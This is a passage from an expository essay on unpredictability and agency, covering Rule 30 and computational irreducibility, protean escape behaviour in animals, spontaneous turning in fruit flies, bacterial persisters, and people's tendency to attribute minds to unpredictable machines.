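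Morris and colleagues conclude that agent metaphors led students to think of the price as pursuing a lasting goal. A simpler explanation is that students took "climbed" as a hint that the commentator expected further rises. Morris and colleagues reply that a hint should work as well with a table as with a graph. But the difference between graphs and tables was not statistically significant for the students' own predictions, which weakens this reply. The effect also seemed to come largely from what students thought the commentator expected. The paper reports 64 students, but its test statistics imply about 108, so the size of the experiment is unclear.

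Steady price rises prompted more agent language than erratic movement did. In 1,454 descriptions of share indexes on a CNBC business programme in the first half of 2000, agent metaphors were more common when prices rose, especially when they rose steadily. In a later experiment, students who described price charts in their own words also used the most agent language for steady rises. Reversals along the way made a rise sound slightly less like an action and a fall slightly more like one, but the direction of the trend mattered far more. A steady rise is not necessarily predictable, however, and experiments with gadgets and robots test the effect of predictability more directly.

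An agent metaphor can also discourage people from following a trend. Morris and colleagues cite the investor Benjamin Graham, who asked readers of *The Intelligent Investor* to imagine a salesman named Mr. Market. He calls every day offering to sell a company, and depending on his mood he asks far more or far less than it is worth. Graham wanted readers to work out the company's value for themselves and ignore Mr. Market's mood.

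## Rule 30: full information and no known shortcut

Rule 30 is a computer program short enough to write on one line. Anyone can know its rule and starting state exactly, and it involves no chance, but nobody has found a way to predict its distant future with much less computation than running it step by step. Unlike meteorologists and traders, who lack information, someone forecasting Rule 30 lacks only computing power.

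### One rule and a single 1

The program works on an endless row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. To produce the next row, it gives every cell a new value that depends on the cell and its two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is.

Suppose the first row has a single 1 and is otherwise all 0s. The cell just left of the 1 becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1), which is 1. The middle cell becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0), also 1, and the cell just right of it becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0), again 1. Every other cell stays 0. The second row is therefore 111, and repeating the procedure gives the next three:

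```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Programs like this, in which every cell of a grid follows the same rule about its neighbours, are called cellular automata. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule must give a 0 or a 1 for each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules of this simplest kind. For the combinations from 111 down to 000, Rule 30 gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, which is 30 in binary.

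The column of cells below the original 1 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and continues with no visible pattern. Stephen Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of its first billion cells are 1s. The number of heads in a billion fair coin flips typically differs from half a billion by about 16,000, so a difference of about 25,000 is unremarkable. Every possible sequence of up to 22 digits also appears in the column. For many years Wolfram's company used Rule 30 to generate random numbers in its software, much as the card shuffler used a pseudorandom number generator.

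Other parts of the pattern are orderly. The left side settles into regular stripes, but over the first 100,000 steps the edge of the striped region moved away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step.

Anyone who knows the rule can find a cell in the centre column by running the program, and Wolfram's desktop computer took less than 0.4 seconds to produce the first 100,000. But the cell n steps down the column depends on roughly n²/2 earlier cells, so looking ten times as far ahead takes about a hundred times as much work. Finding the millionth cell this way takes about half a trillion updates.

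### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Rule 90 is even simpler than Rule 30, because it ignores the centre cell:

new cell = left XOR right

Its distant future is easy to calculate. After two steps, each cell equals

(two places left XOR itself) XOR (itself XOR two places right).

The cell's own old value appears twice and cancels out, because any value XORed with itself gives 0. That leaves only the cells two places to the left and right. By the same argument, a cell's value after four steps depends only on the cells four places away, after eight steps on the cells eight places away, and so on for every power of two.

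To jump 1,000 steps ahead, a forecaster can split 1,000 into 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8 and make six jumps. If the first row has a single 1, each jump replaces every 1 with two, one on either side at the distance of the jump. After 1,000 steps, the 1s are therefore at the positions

±512 ± 256 ± 128 ± 64 ± 32 ± 8,

counted from the centre. The cell 24 places to the right is a 1, because 512 − 256 − 128 − 64 − 32 − 8 = 24. The cell 26 places to the right is a 0, because all these positions are multiples of 8. For automata like this one, the work of finding a single cell grows only with the logarithm of n, as Natal and Al-saadi (2025), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, note.

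*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) applies the same cancellation to Rule 102, in which each cell's new value is its old value XOR its right neighbour's. After 1,024 steps, a cell is the XOR of two cells in the first row. Computing that cell step by step takes 524,800 updates.

This method fails for Rule 30 because of the OR. If 1 + 1 counts as 0, as it does in XOR, then the rule is

new cell = left + centre + right + (centre × right).

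Without the last term this would be Rule 150, which has shortcuts like those of Rule 90. Because of that term, the formula for a cell keeps growing as you look more steps ahead, and as far as Wolfram can tell, it never simplifies enough to save work.

### What "no shortcut" means

Since the early 1980s, Wolfram has argued that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is "no way to significantly reduce the amount of computational work needed" to determine what they do. People often put this more loosely, saying that the only way to find the nth state is to go through all the earlier ones.

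Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, explain why the loose version fails. A program could run Rule 30 but store every row with its first cell flipped, correcting that cell only in the requested row. It would never produce the earlier rows exactly, so under the loose definition it would count as avoiding them, even though it saves no work. The same trick works for any automaton, so no automaton would count as irreducible.

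Another definition, based only on speed, calls a process irreducible if no program gets the answer faster than a simulation does. Zwirn and Delahaye consider this too weak, because a program could take just as long but reach the answer by a different route. The digits of π show that a different route may be no faster. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to find the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones, which mathematicians had assumed was impossible, but according to Wolfram the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

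Zwirn and Delahaye therefore require every program to follow nearly the same route as the simulation. Write T(n) for the time the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n. A program stays close to the simulation if it produces, in order, some piece of data for each row, and a fixed procedure can turn the nth piece into row n in a time F(n) that is small compared with the average time per row:

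F(n) / (T(n)/n) → 0 as n grows.

An automaton is irreducible if every program that gives the correct row for every n stays close to the simulation in this sense. The definition is limited to programs that work for every n because a program that only had to produce row 1,000 could store that row.

So no program can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes the rows of an irreducible automaton can be modified to write out each row in full as it goes. By the definition, the extra work is negligible compared with T(n). The modified program is a step-by-step simulation, so it needs about T(n) steps or more, and the original program must have needed nearly as many.

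The definition has a weakness when applied to whole rows. Simulating Rule 30 takes about n steps per row, and row n has 2n + 1 cells. If a program stored every row with its 0s and 1s swapped, restoring a row would take longer than the definition allows, so the program would count as a different route even though it saves no work. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) later revised the definitions to make them more robust.

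### Chaos and undecidability

Irreducibility is different from chaos, which makes forecasts fail when the estimate of the starting state is slightly off. The doubling map is chaotic, but someone who knows that it starts at exactly 0.3 can predict any later value, because after the first step the values repeat every four steps. Rule 30 also starts from an exactly known state, but nobody has found a comparable way to skip ahead.

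It is also different from undecidability. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever.

Alan Turing's work on computing machines in the 1930s led to a proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could do this correctly for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

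The halting problem also applies to Rule 110, another of the 256 simple automata. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that with a suitable first row it can carry out any computation a computer can. For each program, therefore, some first row makes Rule 110 run it, and a particular pattern of cells can mark that the program has stopped. No algorithm can determine, for every first row, whether that pattern will ever appear, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

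Anyone can find out what Rule 110 does in its first thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. The undecidable questions are about what it does over unlimited time. Irreducibility is about how much work it takes to answer questions that a simulation is certain to answer.

Undecidability also applies only to classes of questions. Whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever starts repeating is a single question, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. The answer might still be unprovable from the usual axioms of mathematics. Wolfram considers this possible, although almost none of the natural problems that mathematicians have settled turned out that way.

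### Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible

Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30 only as a candidate for irreducibility. In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column, starting from a single 1:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic, so that it never settles into repeating the same sequence forever?
2. Do 0s and 1s occur equally often in the long run?
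3. Does finding the nth cell take an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to n?

The third question is the closest to irreducibility. A "yes" to it would imply a "yes" to the first, because if the column eventually repeated, a program could look up any distant cell by its place in the cycle. But a "yes" to the third would not prove full irreducibility, because it would still allow a method that takes about n steps. The direct method takes about n², so for the millionth cell, such a method would reduce half a trillion updates to about a million.

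All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page on a personal website about the prizes and related problems. Research papers from the previous month also state that their results do not settle the questions.

Wolfram strongly suspects that no shortcut exists. The column passed every test of randomness he tried, and he could not train a neural network to predict it with 2019 technology. These results are some evidence, but a pattern can look complicated and still have a shortcut. The powers of 3, written one below another in base 6, form an irregular pattern that a cellular automaton can generate row by row. But a forecaster can skip to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ with 14 multiplications, by squaring repeatedly instead of multiplying by 3 a thousand times.

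Mathematicians also can't conclude that no shortcut exists just because a long search has failed to find one. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that multiplies integers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. Experts had widely believed that n log n was the best possible bound.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Zwirn and Delahaye cite, proves that some computations have no large shortcut. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about n²(log n)² steps but not in n². The theorem does not show whether Rule 30 is one of these computations. Wolfram notes that almost all known lower bounds for specific problems are little more than the time needed to read the input. For the millionth cell of Rule 30, the input is the number one million, which has only 20 binary digits.

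Natal and Al-saadi found a small shortcut that combines several steps of an automaton into one. Three steps of Rule 30 turn seven neighbouring cells into one, so a program can compute the results for all 128 possible groups of seven in advance, store them in a table and then move three steps at a time. Combining more steps saves more time, but each additional step makes the table four times as large. Choosing the best number of steps to combine for each n reduces the work for a whole row from about n² to about n²/log n.

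This does not refute irreducibility as Zwirn and Delahaye define it. The calculation assumes that a computer can look up any entry in a huge table in one step, whereas they measure time on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that must move along its tape one cell at a time. The saving is also very small in practice. Natal and Al-saadi found that an ordinary, well-optimised simulation was several times faster than the table method for any reasonable number of steps. They estimate that a table combining 27 steps would take up 4.5 petabytes and would overtake the ordinary method after about 60 years.

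### What is known about the centre column

The best partial answers concern the first prize question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Wolfram explains that the proof depends on running the rule sideways. If someone knows a cell, its right neighbour and the cell's next value, they can work out its left neighbour:

left = new cell XOR (centre OR right)

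Suppose two adjacent columns both start repeating after some step, with a common period. The formula then makes the column to their left repeat from the same step with the same period, and so on for every column further left. But a column far enough to the left is still all 0s at that point and stays that way for more than a full period, because the pattern has not reached it yet. If it were repeating, it would have to remain 0 forever. The left edge of the pattern is always a 1, however, so when the edge arrives the column contains a 1, which is a contradiction. (A similar argument covers columns that are not adjacent.)

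This leaves open whether one column alone, such as the centre one, could repeat. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, September 2026) rules out the simplest kind of repetition, in which a column eventually becomes all 0s or all 1s. The result holds for every first row with a finite, nonzero number of 1s.

Condrey showed that for a column to stay 0 from some row onwards, that row would need a 1 in every other cell on its left side, without end. A pattern that starts with finitely many 1s can never contain such a row, so no column can stay 0. If a column stayed 1, the sideways formula would give 1 XOR (1 OR right), which is 0, for the column on its left. That column would then stay 0, which has just been ruled out. Only the result for 0s was new, since the result for 1s already followed from Jen's work.

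The proof uses the OR in Rule 30, and its conclusion is false for Rule 90. If the first row of Rule 90 has 1s on either side of a 0, the pattern stays symmetrical and the centre cell is always 0. Condrey makes no claim about columns that alternate between 0 and 1 or repeat in longer cycles, so the first prize question remains open.

The second question is much easier to answer for random starting rows than for a single 1. After n steps, the centre cell depends on 2n + 1 cells of the first row. The leftmost of these affects it only through a chain of XORs, so flipping that cell always flips the result. Exactly half of all possible starting rows therefore give a 1. But *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) points out that this does not settle the prize question, which starts from a single 1. The average over all starting rows can be one half even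 if a particular row gives far more 1s than 0s.

Progress on the third question has mostly meant ruling out very simple shortcuts. Rule 150 has such a shortcut for the column next to the centre. The nth cell depends only on whether the number of 0s at the end of n, written in binary, is even or odd. A machine with a few internal states and no other memory can check this by reading the digits from last to first. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) uses the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column to prove that a machine of this type would need at least 8,191 states to compute that column. A larger machine might still work, and so might another type of shortcut.

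### Predicting the outline

A forecaster who does not need every cell may have an easier task. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed this in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004), by coarse-graining cellular automata. They divided a row into blocks of N cells, summarised each block with a single value, and looked for a new, simpler rule that described how the summaries change. For the new rule to be exact, two procedures must always agree:

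summary of (the row after N steps) = new rule applied once to (summary of the row)

The first procedure runs the original automaton in full and then discards the detail, whereas the second discards the detail at the start and does the rest without it.

Rule 146 is a good example. It gives 1 for the combinations 111, 100 and 001 and 0 for the rest, and it produces irregular patterns from most starting rows. Suppose the row is divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as full if it is 111. Under Rule 146, three consecutive 1s can only come from five in the row before, which can only come from seven, which can only come from nine. So a block is full after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were full at the start.

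The summaries therefore follow Rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This rule is easy to predict, because every run of full blocks loses one block from each end at each step. A run of 101 full blocks disappears after 51 steps of Rule 128, or 153 steps of Rule 146. A forecaster can work this out without calculating any cells of Rule 146, but learns nothing about how the 0s and 1s are arranged in blocks that are not full.

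Israeli and Goldenfeld also coarse-grained Rule 110, so even a universal automaton can be predictable at some level of detail. This is consistent with the undecidability of its long-term behaviour, because the coarse-grained descriptions leave out the patterns that the undecidable questions are about.

A summary can be exact and still almost useless. Under Rule 110, no row ever produces the sequence 01010 in the next row. If someone divides the cells into blocks of five and records only whether each block is 01010, the forecast after the first step is always "no" for every block. The value of coarse-graining depends on whether it keeps features the forecaster cares about, as it did for the AI weather models.

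According to Zwirn, the method seems not to work on Rule 30 at all. Someone can still make a statistical forecast, for example that about half of the next million cells in the centre column will be 1s. That would probably be right, but it extrapolates from the cells already computed, and until someone answers the second prize question, nobody can be sure that the proportion will stay near half.

### A counterexample without life or aims

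Rule 30 is neither alive nor an agent under the working definitions. It has no chemistry to maintain and belongs to no evolving population. It does not act towards any outcome. If someone flips a cell partway through a run, the rule produces a different pattern from then on, and nothing restores the original.

Rule 30 shows that unpredictability is not sufficient for life or agency even when observers have complete information, which observers of coins and storms lack. Rule 30 may have an undiscovered shortcut, but the conclusion would still hold, because the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some ordinary calculations have no large shortcut, and solving a hard mathematical problem does not make a calculation alive. Rule 110 is a stronger example, because no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term future, even with unlimited computation.

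Zwirn and Delahaye raise the possibility that the process leading from inanimate matter to life is irreducible. If it is, that might help explain why life is hard to understand, but it would not mean that irreducible processes are alive. It is a separate question whether irreducibility could give free will to something that is already an agent.

Universality complicates the case of Rule 110, as some first row would make it run a chess program, which meets the working definition of agency. The agency would come from that arrangement of cells, since the same rule leaves a row of 0s unchanged. Agency would also make some forecasts easier, because someone who knew the cells were running a strong chess program could expect it to capture an undefended queen without computing the rows in between.

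## Cockroaches and fruit flies: animals that make themselves hard to predict

Unlike coins, storms and Rule 30, prey animals can benefit from being hard to predict, because a predator that knows which way its prey will run can get there first. If evolution has made some animals unpredictable for this reason, their unpredictability serves a purpose, and they are the strongest biological case for a link between unpredictability and agency.

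Biologists call such behaviour protean, after Proteus, a Greek sea god who changed shape to avoid capture. D. A. Humphries and P. M. Driver set out the idea in 1970, defining it as behaviour irregular enough to stop another animal predicting in detail where the first will be or what it will do. Examples include zigzagging, spinning and scattering as a group. Humphries and Driver argued that natural selection favoured this irregularity.

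Some predators exploit prey that always escape in the same way. In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait*, the neurobiologist Brembs (2010) describes how the tentacled snake catches fish. When a fish senses a sudden pressure change on one side, it bends into a C shape and darts the other way. The snake triggers this response with a part of its body well behind its head, so the fish darts into its mouth. Birds called painted redstarts startle flies into jumping, then catch them against the bright sky.

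### Guessing left or right

Suppose a predator must commit itself to one side before its prey moves, and catches the prey whenever it picks the correct side. If the prey flees left with probability p and the predator goes left with probability q, then

chance of capture = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the prey flees left 70% of the time, a predator that always goes left catches it 70% of the time. A predator that goes left in 70% of attacks catches it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the prey flees left half the time, the predator catches it half the time, no matter how often the predator goes left.

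Fleeing in each direction equally often is not enough, because the order must also be unpredictable. Prey that alternated between left and right would flee left half the time, but a predator that remembered the last escape could always predict the next one.

The best mixture also depends on the surroundings. Suppose there is thick grass on the left, where a predator catches the prey only half the time even if it picks the correct side. If the prey goes left with probability p, the predator succeeds with probability p/2 by going left and 1 − p by going right. The two are equal when p is 2/3, and the predator then succeeds in a third of its attacks whichever side it picks. The prey should therefore favour the grass without becoming predictable. If it always ran there, a predator that always went left would catch it half the time.

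### Four directions from the wind

A cockroach turns and runs when it feels a puff of air, such as one from an approaching predator. In *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories*, Domenici, Booth and colleagues (2008) startled five cockroaches 75 to 93 times each with puffs from many directions, and filmed 431 escapes. They measured the direction of each escape, with 0° being straight towards the source of the puff and 180° straight away from it.

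The escapes clustered around four directions, at about 97°, 124°, 150° and 177°. Another 86 cockroaches, each startled only once, escaped in nearly the same four directions, so the clusters did not come from mixing insects with different habits. The directions are fixed relative to the threat. The angles through which the cockroaches turned their bodies were spread evenly rather than clustered around four values, and those that ran almost straight ahead were mostly already facing in one of the four directions.

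Running in a completely random direction would be the least predictable, but it would sometimes take a cockroach towards the predator. Most of the escapes fell between 90° and 180°, the range that earlier theory had identified as best. Domenici (2011) reviewed research on animals from insects to mammals and found that, in most of the groups, escapes varied greatly within a limited range.

A predator could partly predict a cockroach's path, though Brembs writes that it cannot. A predator that knew the four directions could rule out most others, and the wind's direction narrows the choice further. When the puff came from behind, for example, the cockroaches stopped using the 97° and 124° directions.

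Domenici and colleagues think cockroaches benefit from having several escape directions, and that it doesn't matter which ones. When they reanalysed two older sets of cockroach data, they again found several clusters of escape directions, but at different angles. Their own experiment could not show whether the variation saves cockroaches, because it involved no predators.

### Does a varied escape work better?

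Geometry alone can produce several preferred escape directions. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, launched a model of a predatory fish at young red sea bream and filmed 264 escapes. They assumed that a predator lunges in a straight line and stops after a certain distance. The prey can escape by moving sideways out of the predator's path or by swimming beyond the end of the lunge. Heading for the corner between these two exits takes longer. In one example, a fish escapes at 140° or 170° but not at 157°. The prey would have these separate escape directions even if the predator never learned anything about its prey.

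The bream did become less predictable when the choice mattered less. They took the better route 81% of the time when it gave them an advantage of more than 6 milliseconds, but only 55% of the time when the advantage was under 2 milliseconds. Kawabata and colleagues see this as a strategy that makes the fish harder for predators to predict while losing them little time. The fish may also be unable to tell two almost equal routes apart.

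Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, directly tested the benefit of unpredictable escapes. They trained blue acaras, fish that hunt guppies, to chase artificial prey that a robot under the tank moved with magnets. For some fish, the prey fled at the same angle in all 20 trials, while for others the angle was random.

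The acaras with predictable prey learned the fixed escape angles, since they adjusted their speed before the prey moved. But they caught their prey no faster than the fish with unpredictable prey did. The fish with unpredictable prey approached at a moderate speed and accelerated harder during the chase when the prey fled partly towards them. This extra effort might matter in a longer pursuit, but the experiment showed no clear benefit to the prey from fleeing unpredictably.

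The acaras could correct their course after the prey moved, which the left-right game assumes a predator cannot do. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that unpredictable escapes may work better against predators that ambush their prey. Other evidence better supports the idea that unpredictability helps prey escape. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes an experiment in which people hunting groups of targets on a computer caught predictable targets more often than erratic ones. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2017), in *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, credit unpredictable paths with helping desert rodents evade predators. Evolution has probably favoured unpredictability in some escapes, but varied escapes alone don't prove that it has.

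### Turning with nothing to turn towards

A cockroach's escape is a reaction to a puff of air, but fruit flies vary their behaviour even when nothing around them changes. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued flies to small hooks and suspended them in a drum, where they flew in place while an instrument measured the twisting force each time they tried to turn. For 30 minutes, 13 flies saw only even white light, yet they all kept making sharp attempts to turn. Two comparison groups, also of 13 flies each, saw a stripe or a regular pattern that moved as they tried to turn.

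The simplest explanation is that noise in the fly's brain triggers turns at random. To test this, Maye and colleagues compared the times between turns with several kinds of random sequence.

If the flies turned at random but at a constant average rate, long gaps between turns would be rare. The flies had more of them than this would produce. A rate that itself drifts at random can produce more long gaps, so the researchers simulated that too. They then shuffled the order of the gaps in both the simulated and the real sequences. Shuffling changed a measure of the pattern in the flies' sequences but made no clear difference in the simulated ones, so the length of a fly's gap depended partly on earlier gaps, as if the fly had some memory. A chain of random processes that drive one another can also have a memory, but the version fitted to the flies had weaker long-range patterns than the flies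 did.

In the last test, the team tried to forecast the fly's turning behavior. They used a method related to one that George Sugihara, a member of the team, had used to forecast measles from similar stretches of past cases. The forecasts improved when the team gave more weight to moments when the fly had behaved similarly, which is a sign of nonlinear dynamics, the kind that can produce chaos. The improvement was small for the gaps between turns and clearer for the continuous record of turning force. Maye and colleagues concluded that a nonlinear process in the brain starts many of the turns and amplifies small differences, with some noise added.

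The tests rule out several simple kinds of noise, though not every possible random process. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér reanalysed the fly data in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* (2023), using a measure based on the shortest program that could produce a sequence. They also concluded that the flies did not behave randomly. The claim that the brain process is unstable has weaker support, because it relies partly on a computer model that could reproduce either the look of the flies' turning or its nonlinear signature, but not both.

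Maye and colleagues inferred an organised process inside the flies entirely from order in their behaviour, which was somewhat more predictable than that of the random models. They suggest that the pattern of turns helps a fly search for scarce food, but they did not test this.

### Brembs's argument for free action

Brembs, who took part in the fly study, argues that variability of this kind is the biological basis of free will. He thinks competitors and predators exploit predictable animals, so evolution favoured brains that generate variation and control how much of it reaches behaviour. An animal with such a brain can act differently in identical circumstances, and it can start actions itself instead of only responding to events. He uses "free will" to mean a trait that animals have in different degrees, and he does not think it requires consciousness or a soul.

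Brembs accepts that randomness alone is not freedom, since nobody holds a person responsible for harm done during an epileptic seizure. He therefore adopts an older two-stage model, in which one process generates possible actions and another chooses among them based on the individual's desires and motives.

The best evidence for this comes from training experiments. A tethered fly at first tries to turn left and right about equally often. If an experimenter heats it whenever it starts to turn left, it learns to stop turning left. The fly has no way to know which of its movements controls the heat, so it has to try different ones. It then keeps those that work. This selection makes its behaviour count as acting towards an outcome and so meets the working definition of agency, which variation alone would not do.

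Rats can also control how random their choices are. In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) had rats play against computer opponents. The rats usually used experience to outguess an opponent, but against one they could not beat this way, they switched to choices that looked random and ignored earlier results. Some crustaceans also become less predictable when they detect signs of a predator, according to *Condition dependence of (un)predictability in escape behavior of a grasshopper species*. However, in *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, people who turned more to random choices after losing had less success, although the researchers think random choice may be a safe fallback against a strong opponent.

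One objection to Brembs is that machines can also vary their behaviour spontaneously. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* reports that robots with deterministic internal rules produced variations whose source an observer could not identify. If spontaneous variation were enough for free action, these robots would act freely. Brembs can reply that a brain's variation has an evolved function and feeds into selection, but then those features provide most of the support for his conclusion, and unpredictability adds little.

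*There Is No Free Won't*, a study of people deciding whether to hold back an action, concludes that these decisions may come partly from random background fluctuations in the brain. If so, an unexplained choice is poor evidence that the person controlled it. The two-stage model could still be right, because it allows for chance.

Brembs also overstates how strongly natural selection acts against predictability when he writes that it "can never be an evolutionarily stable strategy". He acknowledges that the jump redstarts exploit works perfectly well for flies in most circumstances. A fixed response can persist if few predators exploit it and hesitating would be more dangerous.

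### Regular behaviour with an aim

Much animal behaviour is very regular. When a male house fly chases a female, he follows her turns with a delay of only about 30 milliseconds. Maye and colleagues note that simple models reproduce the chase closely by converting what he sees into turns. The female's turns look almost random. The male is much easier to predict, but his behaviour is at least as clearly directed at an outcome as hers.

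Animals also show regularities outside pursuit. Brembs's *Invertebrate behavior* (2013) lists nerve circuits that generate the rhythms of swimming in leeches, flight in locusts and walking in stick insects. *Mapping the stereotyped behaviour of freely moving fruit flies* (Berman, Choi and colleagues, 2014) reports that fruit flies spend about half their time on stereotyped actions, such as particular ways of walking and grooming. Flies can also keep a consistent heading for days or weeks, according to *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*.

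Animals can be predictable as a group even when individuals are not. *Collective action or individual choice* (Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 70% of fruit flies choose the bright arm of a maze over the dark one. The geneticist Seymour Benzer, whom Brembs quotes, did a similar experiment in the 1960s and then retested the flies that had gone to the light separately from those that had not. Both groups split in the same proportions as before, so a fly's first choice did not help predict its second.

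### Bacteria that survive without choosing

Variation can serve a purpose even if no individual pursues it. In 1944 the bacteriologist Joseph Bigger noticed that penicillin killed almost all the bacteria in a culture but left a few alive. He called the survivors persisters. Penicillin killed their descendants as easily as it had killed the original population, so the persisters had not become resistant. Many antibiotics work mainly on growing cells, and persisters have almost stopped growing.

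Suppose an antibiotic kills all but 100 dormant cells in a population of a million bacteria. If the survivors start growing again, their descendants will number more than a million after 14 doublings. A population with no dormant cells would have grown about 0.01% larger before the treatment, but the antibiotic would have wiped it out. Biologists call this tradeoff between growth and survival bet-hedging.

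In 2004 Nathalie Balaban and colleagues filmed individual *Escherichia coli* from strains with unusually many persisters, and found that the survivors had been growing slowly before the antibiotic arrived, so their slow growth was not a response to it. Chance differences between genetically identical cells, including noise in gene activity, help determine which ones become dormant. Bacteria also regulate persistence to some extent, since stress such as starvation can raise the number of persisters. But a cell that is dormant when the drug arrives has not chosen to be. Natural selection can preserve the tendency to produce dormant cells because it helps the lineage survive.

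Persisters therefore show that variation can be useful without being evidence of agency. Their variation helps the lineage, but it does not make a dormant cell an agent, just as shuffling cards for a casino's benefit does not make a machine an agent. Useful variation is evidence that evolution or a designer shaped it. It is evidence of agency in the individual only if the individual adjusts it to reach an outcome, as a fly does when it stops making the turns that bring heat.

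## Gadgets and robots: why people see minds in unpredictable things

People often treat an erratic machine as if it had intentions, without checking whether it adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, which means attributing human mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to something that is not human. Experiments suggest that unpredictability encourages anthropomorphism, partly because imagining a mind helps people feel they understand what they are watching.

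### A film about two triangles and a circle

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animated film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a rectangle that could open and close. All but one of the viewers described the shapes as characters in a human drama, with motives and feelings, as Waytz recounts in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (2013).

Heider later wrote that the film, seen purely as movement, is "a chaos of juxtaposed items". A triangle's sudden turn has no obvious geometrical explanation, but it makes sense if the triangle is running away. Viewers can understand the many movements as one story if they suppose that the shapes have motives.

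However, the shapes often sped up and changed direction in response to one another rather than at random. In *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, Waytz, Cacioppo and colleagues used clips in which two triangles seem to persuade or surprise each other, and others in which they just drift, spin or bounce. Healthy viewers described only the first kind in terms of intentions. Drifting and bouncing may not be very hard to predict, so the comparison is not a clean test of unpredictability. Still, viewers of the 1944 film were probably reacting to the shapes' interactions and not only to their irregular paths.

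### When people anthropomorphise

In 1757, the philosopher David Hume described a "universal tendency" to see all beings as like ourselves, which he linked to ignorance of causes and anxiety about the future. Waytz thinks Hume was right about what triggers this tendency but wrong to call it universal. For example, the same driver may start a car without a thought one day and plead with it the next.

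Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of this variation in *On seeing human* (2007). It has three factors:

- **Elicited agent knowledge.** People know more about humans than about most other things, and they apply this knowledge when something reminds them of a human, for example by having a face or a voice.
- **Effectance motivation.** People want to understand, predict and control what is around them, and a mind offers an explanation of puzzling behaviour.
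- **Sociality motivation.** People who lack human company look for it elsewhere.

A magazine article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a test of the third factor. Lonelier people were more likely to attribute human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away so that its owner has to get out of bed to turn it off.

If effectance motivation, the desire to understand and predict things, leads people to imagine minds, they should do so more when something is hard to predict, and also when they have more to gain from predicting it.

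### Computers that crash and robots that surprise

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, tested both predictions. They first asked people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. People who reported more malfunctions also attributed more mind to their computers. This correlation does not show which came first, since someone who already thinks of a computer as stubborn may notice and remember more of its failures.

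Three further studies therefore compared predictable and unpredictable machines. Some participants read descriptions of gadgets that worked either reliably or erratically. In all three studies, people attributed more mental states to the unpredictable gadgets and robots.

One of these studies also scanned participants' brains and found that activity increased in regions people use to think about others' mental states when participants evaluated unpredictable gadgets. Epley took this as a sign that saying a gadget has "a mind of its own" may be more than a metaphor. The scans support the idea that participants were thinking about minds, but people also think about the minds of characters in novels without believing the characters exist.

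In another experiment, all the participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting what it would do. That group anthropomorphised the robot more. This is the best evidence that wanting to predict something leads people to anthropomorphise it, because the robot's behaviour was the same for everyone and only the incentive to predict it differed.

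The last experiment tested whether imagining a mind in something satisfies the wish to understand it. Participants watched short films of a puppy, a humanoid robot, a wheeled alarm clock and a set of moving shapes. They wrote about two of these as if they had human minds and about the other two objectively, then rated how well they understood and could predict each one. They felt more confident about the two they had humanised.

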